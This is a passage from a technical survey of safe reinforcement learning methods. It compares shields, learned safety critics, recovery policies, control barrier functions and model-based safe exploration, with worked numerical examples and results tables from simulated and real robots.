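| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | – |

If the robot speeds up when it is at speed 2 with four free cells before the wall, it moves three cells forward and ends at speed 3 with one free cell left, where a slippery floor makes a crash certain. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow the action because the robot doesn't crash on that step, but the shield blocks it.

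Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. It can list the safe actions, for example "brake" and "hold", before the agent chooses, or it can check the agent's choice and replace it only if that action would break the safety rule.

If the robot starts in an unmarked state and the model covers everything that can happen, it never hits the wall, even in its first episode and even if it picks its actions at random. The designer needs to know the worst effect the floor can have, but not the task reward or how often the floor is slippery. If ice can make the brakes fail completely and the model leaves this out, the guarantee no longer applies. Adding ice to the model doesn't help much, because the opponent would then make the brakes fail every time, and the shield would only let the robot stand still. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) concludes that classical shields are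 practical only for known environments or simple rules.

### Rejecting actions with a learned critic

SQRL uses a learned critic instead of a model. At each step it samples several actions from the policy, discards those whose risk score from the critic is above the cut-off, and picks one of the rest, favouring actions that are more probable under the policy. If every sampled action is above the cut-off, it takes the one with the lowest score. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these fallback actions usually steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much reward for the rest of the episode.

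They prove that every policy the agent uses on the new task stays within the risk limit, under four assumptions:

- the critic is exactly right
- an action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the cut-off
- pre-training covered every state and action that the agent later meets
- in every state that is not a failure, some action leads to another state that is not a failure

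In a deterministic environment, the fourth assumption rules out irrecoverable states, because under it the agent always has an action that avoids failure. The car one metre from the kerb at 80 km/h has no such action. The theorem therefore does not cover irrecoverable states, which are the ones that make safety difficult.

In the experiments, which don't rely on these assumptions, the critic reduced failures. An agent that had to reach a goal past two lava pits fell into them about 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4, and about three times as often without the critic. With the critic, a robot hand dropped a cube less often than with any other method, but plain soft actor-critic learned to turn it better.

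Raising the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.2 made the agent go straight between the lava pits instead of taking the long way around them.

### Handing control to a second policy

A filter that discards bad actions depends on the policy to propose a good one. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train a second policy solely to lower the critic's score. When the task policy proposes an action that scores above the cut-off, the recovery policy acts instead. Training for the task policy can then focus on the task reward.

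The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded examples of failure, which people can collect under supervision. For the navigation tasks, the researchers steered the agent into the nearest obstacle from various starting points.

When the recovery policy overrides the task policy, Recovery RL stores the result under the action the task policy proposed. Suppose the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot away. The task policy then learns that proposing to drive into the wall leads to a turn. If the algorithm stored the result under the turn instead, the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might repeat it indefinitely. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed a block-lifting task.

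Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five other safe methods on six simulated tasks, with ten runs each. All the methods that used a critic had the same one, trained on the same recorded failures. One of them subtracted a multiple of the critic's score from the reward, so it is closely related to SORL. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to each. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, depending on the task. On a real surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles, its ratio was 3 times as high.

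Honari and colleagues got the opposite result when they compared SORL with Recovery RL, but they disabled pre-training. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL did much worse without pre-training, so the results are compatible. Recovery RL is probably the better choice when examples of failure are available beforehand, and SORL may be better when the agent starts without them. The ratio also leaves out the failures that happened while the data was being recorded.

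The recovery policy is a weak point. In the two block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did far better than a model-free one. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The critic had therefore detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy couldn't use the warning. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because the same warning could be used to call a human supervisor.

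#### Whose risk the critic measures

Goodall and Belardinelli object that Recovery RL's critic scores the combined behaviour of both policies, so it can block an action that a good recovery policy could easily make safe. For example, if the combined policy usually brakes too late, the critic rates continuing to drive as dangerous even when the car has room to stop.

RECREG estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and then following the backup policy. The shield therefore allows more actions as the backup policy improves. For example, it lets a car keep driving if the backup policy brakes reliably.

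The designer sets a limit on the chance of failure over a whole run, and RECREG divides it among the steps, so a 5% limit over 100 steps allows 0.05% per step. According to Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, the chance of failure over the run is then at most 5% if the backup policy's risk at the start is below 5%. This bound is slightly too optimistic because the initial risk comes on top of the 5% divided among the steps. Suppose the first step has an unavoidable risk of 4.5%, and the task policy then takes a risk of 0.045% on each of the other 99 steps. RECREG would permit this, but the total risk is about 8.7%.

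RECREG has three modes. The first uses known transition probabilities to compute the risks exactly, so it can protect the agent from the first step onward. The second estimates the probabilities from experience. With 100 states, a failure horizon of 10 and a step budget of 0.05%, its guarantee requires roughly 40 billion visits to every state-action pair, even before including a logarithmic factor. The third is model-free and learns the probability of failing within the failure horizon. It needs no discount because it keeps a separate estimate for each number of remaining steps, but its guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

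In small simulated tasks, RECREG nearly always reached the required level of safety, and fell short mainly in the larger ones. It can also enforce rules that depend on past events, such as one in the Atari game Seaquest that required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. A deep-learning version of RECREG, which uses a learned model of the game, earned more reward than the other methods with a low violation rate.

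### A filter for any task policy

Sue and colleagues train a separate safety agent on the growing failure penalty described earlier. The safety agent's value estimates are high for safe actions. The filter allows a proposed action if its value is above a threshold and otherwise replaces it with the highest-valued action. They prove that with perfect value estimates, the filter keeps the agent in safe states and intervenes only when the agent is about to leave them.

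They tested the filter on a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves forward and steers. The car has to reach a goal in one corner of a square, and the shortest route crosses a forbidden circle in the middle. The next table gives averages over ten runs. An episode counts as safe if it reaches its full length without a violation.

| Method | Return | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 46.38 | 1.7% |
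| Risk-sensitive policy optimisation (RSPO) | 13.37 | 85.5% |
| Filter | 7.08 | 100% |
| Lagrangian method | 2.84 | 100% |
| Reward penalty | −2.10 | 100% |

Of the three methods that were always safe, the filter had the highest return, though it was about 85% lower than the unsafe agent's. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because Sue and colleagues chose its threshold from a parameter sweep. They describe the reward penalty only as large, so the penalty method's poor return may come from the excessive caution that oversized penalties cause.

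The filter also worked with policies it wasn't trained with. Three of these, including one that chose actions at random, were safe in every episode, and a fourth was safe in 98.8% of episodes. Safety in this task therefore came almost entirely from the filter. But the filter acts only after training, so it doesn't reduce violations during training.

The researchers also tried the filter on a real silicone limb that bends when electric current heats the metal coils inside it. The limb cools only passively, so it responds slowly and is hard to model. The safety agent trained in a simulator with a typical error of about 15 degrees, then had to keep the real limb within 30 degrees of vertical during a fixed sequence of commands that would have bent it further. It succeeded only after the researchers raised the threshold from its theoretical value of 0 to 90, which made the filter very conservative.

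Separating the task from safety can also cause deadlock. If the task policy keeps steering towards a goal behind an obstacle and the filter keeps steering away, the car may never reach the goal.

### Changing the action as little as possible

Replacing a slightly risky action with the safest one often changes more than necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* instead computes the smallest change that brings the critic's score up to the required level, an approach related to control barrier functions. For an action u, the correction is

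new u = u + a · shortfall / (|a|² + σ²/λ_s)

Here, a is how quickly the safety score changes with the action, and σ is the disagreement among several critics. The designer sets λ_s, which determines how strictly the filter enforces the requirement.

Suppose a robot proposes a throttle of 0.8, the score is 0.3 too low, and the score falls by 2 for each unit of throttle. If the critics agree, the filter lowers the throttle by 0.15, to 0.65. If they disagree, with σ and λ_s both equal to 1, it lowers the throttle by only 0.12. More disagreement therefore weakens the correction, which seems the opposite of what a safety filter should do. The method partly compensates by giving more weight to the most pessimistic critics when it computes the score.

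The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground and tested it with pushes, noisy actions and uneven terrain. It stayed upright more often than a robot with no filter or one with a filter that predicted only one step ahead. Predicting 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, and the extra interventions sometimes made the robot fail more often.

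Dawood, Siddiquie and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Action Scaling*, shrink risky actions. A network called the regulator multiplies each part of the action by a factor ρ between 0 and 1, and learns to minimise

β · predicted cost − λ_ρ · log ρ

The second term prevents it from shrinking every action to zero. If both weights are 1 and the predicted cost is 4ρ, the best factor is 0.25. If the predicted cost is at most ρ, the action stays unchanged.

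Scaling suits tasks in which large actions cause the harm, such as a running robot with a speed limit. It works poorly for a car approaching a kerb, because the regulator can reduce the throttle but cannot turn it into braking, and shrinking a braking command would slow the car less. Dawood and colleagues report up to 126 times fewer violations than earlier methods on simulated robots, averaged over three runs.

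### Shielding a whole manoeuvre

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, apply a shield to options, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". They start from a logic program that estimates whether the next step is safe, and train a critic to estimate the chance that every step of the option will be safe. For example, if an option has ten steps and each is 95% safe, the whole option is about 60% safe.

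The shield multiplies the probability of each option by its estimated safety and rescales the results. If a policy picks "up" 70% of the time and "left" 30%, and their safety estimates are 0.1 and 0.9, the shielded policy picks "up" 21% of the time. The shield makes a dangerous option less likely, but rules it out only if its estimated safety is zero.

The tests used a simulated grid city, where the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and a violation ends the episode. On the smaller map, the agent involuntarily repeats its last move 30% of the time, so it has to start avoiding pedestrians early. A shield that learned its critic during training had 75% fewer violations on that map than the one-step version, and one with a pre-trained critic had 98% fewer. The tests assume correct safety rules, noise-free sensors and predesigned options.

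Ascari and colleagues also penalized an agent without a shield by a fixed amount for each violation, and tried six amounts. The results are averages over five runs.

| Penalty | Large map: return / violations | Smaller map: return / violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 / 139.9 | 0.716 / 112.0 |
| 0.25 | 0 / 144.4 | 0.693 / 110.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 / 146.9 | 0.681 / 110.0 |
| 0.75 | 0 / 139.4 | 0.704 / 104.3 |
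| 0.9 | 0 / 146.7 | 0.702 / 94.1 |
| 1.0 | 0 / 144.5 | 0.679 / 98.6 |

On the large map, where the safe route includes a long detour, even the smallest penalty stopped the agent from learning the task. The agent probably learned to stay put because it received dozens of penalties before it ever reached the goal. Without a penalty, the same algorithm learned the task but committed many more violations. On the smaller map, increasing the penalty tenfold reduced violations by only about 12%.

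SORL's critic would not help on the large map, because it cannot change a reward of 0. Until the agent first reached the goal, every task reward it had seen would be 0, so the formula for C would also give a penalty close to 0. A shield works even when the agent has not yet earned any reward.

### What a wrong critic does

Suppose a delivery robot can take a ramp, which earns 1 point per step, or a flat path, which earns 0.7. The filter rejects actions with scores above 0.1, and SORL uses λ = 2. The next table shows what happens the first time the robot tries the ramp.

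| The ramp is | Critic's score | Filter | Recovery policy | SORL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.4 | blocks the ramp | drives the robot away | robot crosses, reward falls to 0.2 |
| dangerous | 0.05 | allows the ramp | stays inactive | robot may fall, reward is 0.9 until it does |
| dangerous | 0.4 | blocks the ramp | drives the robot away | robot may fall, reward is 0.2 until it does |

When the critic wrongly scores the ramp as dangerous, the filter is worse than SORL, because a robot with the filter never collects the data that would correct the score. A SORL robot keeps crossing at first, but it also stops if the critic doesn't improve in time, as in the earlier bridge example.

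When the critic misses a real danger, neither method prevents the first fall. The filter blocks the next attempt once the score has risen above 0.1, but SORL first has to record lower rewards, update its value estimates and then change its policy. Its replay buffer also still contains earlier crossings with a reward of 0.9. The robot may fall several more times before the policy changes.

The third row is the best argument for a filter. The critic predicts correctly, perhaps because it has learned from falls on similar ramps, and the filter can use that prediction immediately, whereas SORL can only use it to make later attempts less likely.

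A small error in the critic's score affects a filter more when the score is near the cut-off. A change from 0.09 to 0.11 switches an action from allowed to forbidden, but under SORL it only lowers the reward from 0.82 to 0.78. An error that leaves the score on the same side of the cut-off has no effect on the filter's decision, while under SORL every error changes the reward.

### What the agent learns behind a shield

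An agent behind a shield does not necessarily learn to be safe without it. In the Dubins car task, the filtered agent was safe in every episode, while the task policy without a filter was safe in 1.7%. If a designer removed the filter after training, perhaps to save computing time, the agent would probably drive through the forbidden circle.

How much the policy learns from an intervention depends on which action the algorithm records. Recovery RL records the policy's proposed action with the result of the recovery action that replaced it. If that result is good for the task, training does not discourage the dangerous proposal. If an algorithm records only the executed action, the reward critic gets no data about the blocked action and may overestimate its value.

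RECREG assigns every rejected action a value of 0. The proof requires that rewards are never negative. If a task gave a reward of -1 per step, the rejected action's value of 0 would be higher than the value of any allowed action. The shield would still block the rejected action, but the policy would keep proposing it, so removing the shield would be dangerous.

The receding-horizon method trains the policy to propose actions close to the ones its filter would choose by adding the squared distance between the two to the loss. If the policy proposes a throttle of 0.8 and the filter would choose 0.65, this adds 0.0225. SQRL adds a term that penalises actions with a predicted risk above the cut-off. Both methods should leave the filter less to correct as training continues.

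*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety term and a shield separately and together. The safety term lowers an action's value when the policy often chooses nearby actions with a high predicted cost. A dangerous action that the policy rarely takes therefore gets almost no penalty. The shield samples several actions, uses a learned model to predict where each one leads, and keeps those whose predicted distance from danger exceeds a margin for prediction error.

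On simulated robots whose mass, friction and gravity varied between episodes, either component alone led to fewer violations than the existing methods. Combining them led to the fewest, with competitive returns. The ranking was similar under conditions more extreme than those in training. These results come from three runs per method. USL, discussed in the previous section, was likewise safer with both a critic-based penalty and action correction than with the penalty alone.

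Kwon and colleagues also prove a bound on the share of unsafe steps:

share of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε(1 − δ)

Here δ is the chance that the prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε accounts for steps at which the shield finds no safe action. With the paper's setting of δ = 2% and ε = 0, up to 20 steps in 1,000 could be unsafe. But the theorem doesn't limit ε, and if no sampled action is ever safe, the bound is 100%.

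A shield also has to run for as long as the robot does. Kwon and colleagues' combined method did a full safety check on 7% to 29% of steps, depending on the task, and increased the time per episode from 3.9 to 5.1 seconds in one of the car tasks. A trained SORL agent needs only its policy, because the safety critic changes the reward, which isn't used after training.

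## Safe exploration with a model of the environment

A formal shield protects a robot from the first step onward because the designer has supplied a model of all the ways the environment can behave. Other methods learn most of that model from experience, and the agent can then use it to predict failures before they happen.

### Crashing in simulation first

SORL took its failure penalty from SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimisation), in which Thomas and colleagues combine the penalty with a learned model. The model is an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same experience from different random starting weights. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the next state and how far the true outcome might differ from that prediction. The networks' predictions tend to differ more from one another where there is less data.

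After collecting some data with a random policy, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode with its current policy and stores the transitions.
2. The algorithm retrains the ensemble on all the real data and recalculates C from the range of rewards.
3. Starting from states in the real data, it simulates the current policy for 10 steps. A randomly chosen network makes each prediction.
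4. It trains a soft actor-critic agent on batches of 10% real and 90% simulated transitions.

When a simulated trajectory reaches an unsafe state, the algorithm applies the same penalty as after a real failure. This requires a program that can check any predicted state against the designer's definition of failure. A model-free agent does not need such a program, because it learns only from states it has actually reached.

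### The worst-case update

The safety theorem for SMBPO uses a model that predicts a set of possible next states. An action's value then depends on the worst of them:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · min over possible s′ of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Suppose a car's model predicts three possible next states if the car overtakes. Two have values of 60 and 55, and the third is a crash with a value of −122. With a reward of 1 for the step and γ = 0.99, the worst-case value of overtaking is about −120. An ordinary update that averaged the three would give −1.3.

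The theorem assumes that the set always contains the true next state, so the worst-case value is never higher than the true value. The penalty bound ensures that the true value of every unsafe action is below r_min/(1 − γ), which is −100 for rewards between −1 and 1. Any action with a worst-case value of −100 or more must therefore be safe. If at least one such action exists, an agent that picks the action with the highest worst-case value acts safely.

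In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues used the average because the minimum was too conservative and harmed exploration. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested. In the example, the agent would overtake if its other options were worth less than −1.3, even though one in three predictions is a crash. Going back to the minimum would not fully restore the guarantee, because a handful of predicted states will almost never include the exact next state when states are continuous.

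### SMBPO on four simulated robots

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with five seeds per task. Hopper, Ant and Humanoid had to move forward without falling, and Cheetah had to run without its head touching the ground. The model-free baselines were Recovery RL, SQRL, a Lagrangian method and a version of RCPO that subtracts a safety critic's score from the reward.

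SMBPO reached similar or higher returns with a fraction of the violations. The paper shows this by plotting return against total violations, but gives no table of counts. The same model-based algorithm without the penalty (C = 0) learned about as quickly but failed more often, so the penalty matters as well as the model.

SMBPO's lead over the model-free methods could be because it can recognise an unsafe state before reaching one and needs fewer real episodes to learn, which leaves fewer chances to fail. The tuning may also have put some of the model-free methods at a disadvantage, since Thomas and colleagues chose the safety critic's discount and cut-off to suit Recovery RL, then kept them for the other three. Honari and colleagues compared SORL only with model-free methods, so their experiments don't show whether it fails more or less often than SMBPO.

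### Control barrier functions

SMBPO can still crash while it learns, because nothing checks its real actions. A control barrier function provides such a check. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside a chosen safe set and negative outside it. At each step, the controller must choose an action for which

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) · h(current state)

where η lies between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative.

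For a car driving straight towards a kerb, h can be the distance that would remain after full braking:

h = distance − speed²/16

Here, speed is in metres per second, and 16 is twice the car's maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. At 80 km/h and 51 metres from the kerb, the car has 20 metres to spare. With η = 0.1 and ten steps a second, it may use at most 2 of those 20 metres in the next step. Holding its speed would use 2.2 metres, so it has to brake at least lightly.

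| Distance to spare at 80 km/h | Most it may lose in one step | Least braking required |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 3 m | none |
| 20 m | 2 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| 10 m | 1 m | 4.4 m/s² |
| 5 m | 0.5 m | 6.2 m/s² |
| 0 m | 0 m | 8 m/s² |

With η = 1, the car could hold its speed until it had about 2 metres to spare and then brake as hard as possible. A very small η would make it brake almost fully while the kerb was still far away.

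This calculation depends on knowing how well the brakes work. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) starts with a rough model and learns its errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from measurements and gives a margin of error, which grows with distance from the data. The controller subtracts that margin from its prediction. If it predicts 18.3 metres to spare with a standard deviation of 0.2, subtracting two standard deviations leaves 17.9. That is below the required 18, so the car must brake harder.

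In the RL-CBF algorithm, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent proposes an action, and the controller adds the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. A separate network learns the corrections from earlier rounds, and the algorithm adds the network's output to later proposals. The agent therefore builds on the actions it took instead of the unsafe ones it first proposed.

Cheng and colleagues tested RL-CBF on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The rough model overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. The pendulum never left the safe region during training, but it went far outside when the same learning algorithms ran without the controller. Under the first policy, the controller held the pendulum at the edge of the region. By the end of training, the controller no longer had to intervene.

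In a second test, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep at least 2 metres from its neighbours. Its model ignored drag and described the other drivers inaccurately. RL-CBF never violated the distance limit, whereas almost every trial without the controller had collisions, even late in training. One of the two learning algorithms never found a good driving policy, but the controller still kept it safe.

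The designer has to supply a valid safe set in advance, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that finding one is difficult and takes a lot of computing. The car's set follows from the formula for stopping distance, but a walking robot has no formula that simple. Also, a margin of two standard deviations covers the true error about 95% of the time at any one state, which is a much weaker assurance than 95% safety over thousands of steps.

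### Enlarging a certified safe set

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) lets the agent itself enlarge the safe set. The agent starts with a policy that is safe in a small region around a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright. Safety is defined by the region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy always brings the system back to the target without leaving the set.

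To certify such a region, they use a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of the ground in a bowl. If every step from every state below a certain height leads further down, the system can never leave the region. The agent doesn't know exactly where a step leads, so it requires the highest plausible v after the step to be lower than the current v.

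If v = x², where x is the pendulum's angle from upright, then v is 0.64 at x = 0.8. Suppose the model predicts that the next angle will be 0.75, give or take 0.10. The next angle could then be as large as 0.85, where v is 0.72. The agent can't certify the state at x = 0.8 because v might increase. After more measurements nearby, the margin shrinks to 0.02. The largest plausible next angle is now 0.77, where v is 0.59, so the agent can certify the state.

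The agent gathers data where its model is most uncertain, but only through actions whose next state is certain enough to lie inside the region. It then updates the model and the policy, and certifies the largest region it can. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the system never leaves the true region of attraction. They also prove that after finitely many measurements, the agent finds everything that an agent with nearly exact knowledge of the dynamics could certify from the same start. The second result applies to an idealised version of the algorithm that is too hard to compute.

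The test of the practical version used a simulated pendulum with limited torque and a starting model that underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and control had improved greatly, and the pendulum never fell.

The algorithm checks the condition on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, a grid over a pendulum's angle and speed has 10,000 points, but a grid for a robot with 12 state variables would have 10²⁴. Wendl and colleagues also object that the method relies on manually resetting the system at every time step.

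### Certifying policies instead of states

Later methods avoid the grid by checking whether a whole policy is safe. In *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), a policy counts as safe if its expected cost stays within the budget under the worst dynamics that fit the data. The agent first runs the safe policies that are most informative about the environment, which lets it certify more policies as safe, and only then works on the task.

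With Gaussian processes on two simple control tasks, ActSafe incurred no safety costs during learning. A version that relied on the model's average prediction did incur costs, though it ended with a higher reward. For tasks with camera images, ActSafe used neural networks instead and began with 200,000 steps of data collection with no safety requirement. The image-based agent then had far fewer violations than competing methods, but an untrained robot is most dangerous during those first steps.

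*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for a safe set of states that grows as the model becomes more certain. SOOPER, the algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, uses a model to decide when its cautious starting policy should take over. It adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost the cautious policy would incur after the proposed action. If the cost so far is 2 and the estimate is 3.5, the total exceeds a budget of 5, so the cautious policy takes over. In simulated training, each takeover ends the episode with a reward equal to the cautious policy's estimated return, so the agent learns to avoid takeovers when it can safely achieve a higher return.

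Wendl and colleagues trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, SOOPER earned about twice the reward of its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. This is stronger evidence about physical safety than any result for SORL, SCPO or SMPO, though the starting policy came from a simulator built on known physics.

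In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) draw several possible dynamics models and accept a policy only if it meets the budget in every one. Suppose the budget is 2 and five models predict costs of 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0. The average is only 1.3, but the policy is rejected because the last prediction is over budget. On another race car task, this rule kept the car within its limit over three runs, while a version that used the average cost estimate had higher costs during training.

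The theorem may require a very large number of sampled models, but Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. Their race car also started with prior knowledge from a dataset of real drives. The guarantees for ActSafe, SOOPER and this method all limit expected cost, so they can still allow occasional crashes.

### World models that predict video

A world model is a learned simulator, often one that predicts what a robot's camera will see. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) trains agents entirely inside one, so they enter no real unsafe states during training. This does not count any unsafe states entered while collecting the data to build the simulator. A model-free agent learning the same driving task in the actual environment spent about 50,000 steps on the grass.

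*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and instructions into movements. A video model predicts the result of each planned movement. One network estimates whether the task succeeds, and another estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier to balance task success against collision risk.

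On a benchmark with obstacles near the target object, SafeDojo completed the task without a collision 8.25 percentage points more often than the best competing method. With obstacles in positions it had not trained on, it did only about as well as the best model-free method. Its collision data came from 1,500 recorded simulator runs per group of four tasks, and half of those runs had collisions. It needed no unsafe data from the real robot arm.

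*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) points out that an accurate model has to include dangerous states, but that an agent that avoids them perfectly never collects data about them. Recorded or simulated accidents can supply this data only if they resemble accidents the real robot could have.

### Errors that grow with each prediction

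The main objection to models is that their errors compound. Suppose each prediction step adds 1 centimetre of error to the predicted position and enlarges the existing error by 20%. The predicted position is then off by 26 centimetres after 10 steps and by about 8 metres after 28 steps.

SMBPO limits this by simulating only 10 steps at a time and always starting from a real state. Thomas and colleagues tried 5 and 10 steps, and 10 worked slightly better. Ideally, though, the simulation should be longer than the failure horizon. At 80 km/h, the car travels 22 metres in 10 steps, while a crash becomes certain 31 metres from the kerb. A simulation that starts at the last safe moment ends before the impact, so the agent won't recognise the mistake unless its value estimates already include the danger. At 50 km/h, the car needs 12 metres to stop and covers 14 in the simulation, so the agent can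 foresee the crash in time.

SafeDojo uses longer simulations and trains its video model on occasional frozen frames to make it more robust to its own imperfect predictions. Latyshev and colleagues let the agent follow a plan from the model only if the plan's estimated reward is at least as high as that of a separately trained safe policy and its estimated cost is no higher. Otherwise the safe policy acts. This helps when the model produces a poor plan, but not when the estimates wrongly rate a dangerous plan as good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends using a world model to detect danger earlier, not to replace a safety layer.

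### Caution far from the data

Accounting for uncertainty creates the opposite problem by making the agent too cautious. Far from the data, a set of predictions must be very wide to be sure of including the true outcome, and the worst prediction in it is often a crash. There may then be no action that reaches the value of −100 required by SMBPO's theorem. The robot that never crossed the safe bridge would have the same trouble here, because its model is least certain about a bridge it has never crossed.

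The usual reply is to explore the edge of the known region on purpose, as ActSafe and the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues do. A robot could take a few steps onto the bridge if it can certify a way back, then use what it learns to certify the next few. Vignola and colleagues require a minimum amount of new information from each episode, so the agent explores only when doing the task would teach it too little.

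Careful expansion can still miss the best policy. Vignola and colleagues point out that the safe policies may form separate groups with only unsafe ones between them. For example, if a motorcycle is stable at low and high speeds but falls at the speeds in between, an agent that starts slowly and changes its speed gradually will never discover that riding fast is safe.

### Four approaches compared

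Predicting the effects of actions also takes time. An SMBPO run took up to 72 hours on one graphics processor. *WAtcher* (2026), a guard for robot arms, generates a short video predicting what each proposed action would do. Two processing steps per video were enough, since using ten quadrupled the delay and left the guard's accuracy almost unchanged.

| | Critic-shaped reward (SORL) | Learned filter (SQRL) | Formal shield | Model-based exploration |
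|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge needed | A failure signal, a failure horizon and a target for Δ | A failure signal, a cut-off and usually pre-training | A safety rule and a model of every possible outcome | SMBPO: a test for unsafe states. Methods with guarantees: also a safe starting policy or set and limits on the model's error |
| Safety in the first episodes | None | Little without pre-training | Full, if the model is right | SMBPO: none. Methods with guarantees: high probability of meeting the safety requirement |
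| Kind of guarantee | The optimal policy is safe in deterministic tasks | Risk stays below a limit if the critic is exact | The agent never breaks the rule | The safety requirement holds throughout learning with high probability (SMBPO's theorem covers only an idealised version) |
| Effect of estimation error | Distorts the reward and can keep the agent off safe routes | Lets dangerous actions through or blocks safe ones | No learned estimate, but an outcome missing from the model voids the guarantee | Grows with each predicted step, and allowing for it shrinks the region the agent may explore |
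| Computing cost | Two extra networks in training, nothing afterwards | A critic check at every step, including after training | A large calculation beforehand, then a quick check at every step | Heavy training, plus a check at every step in some methods |
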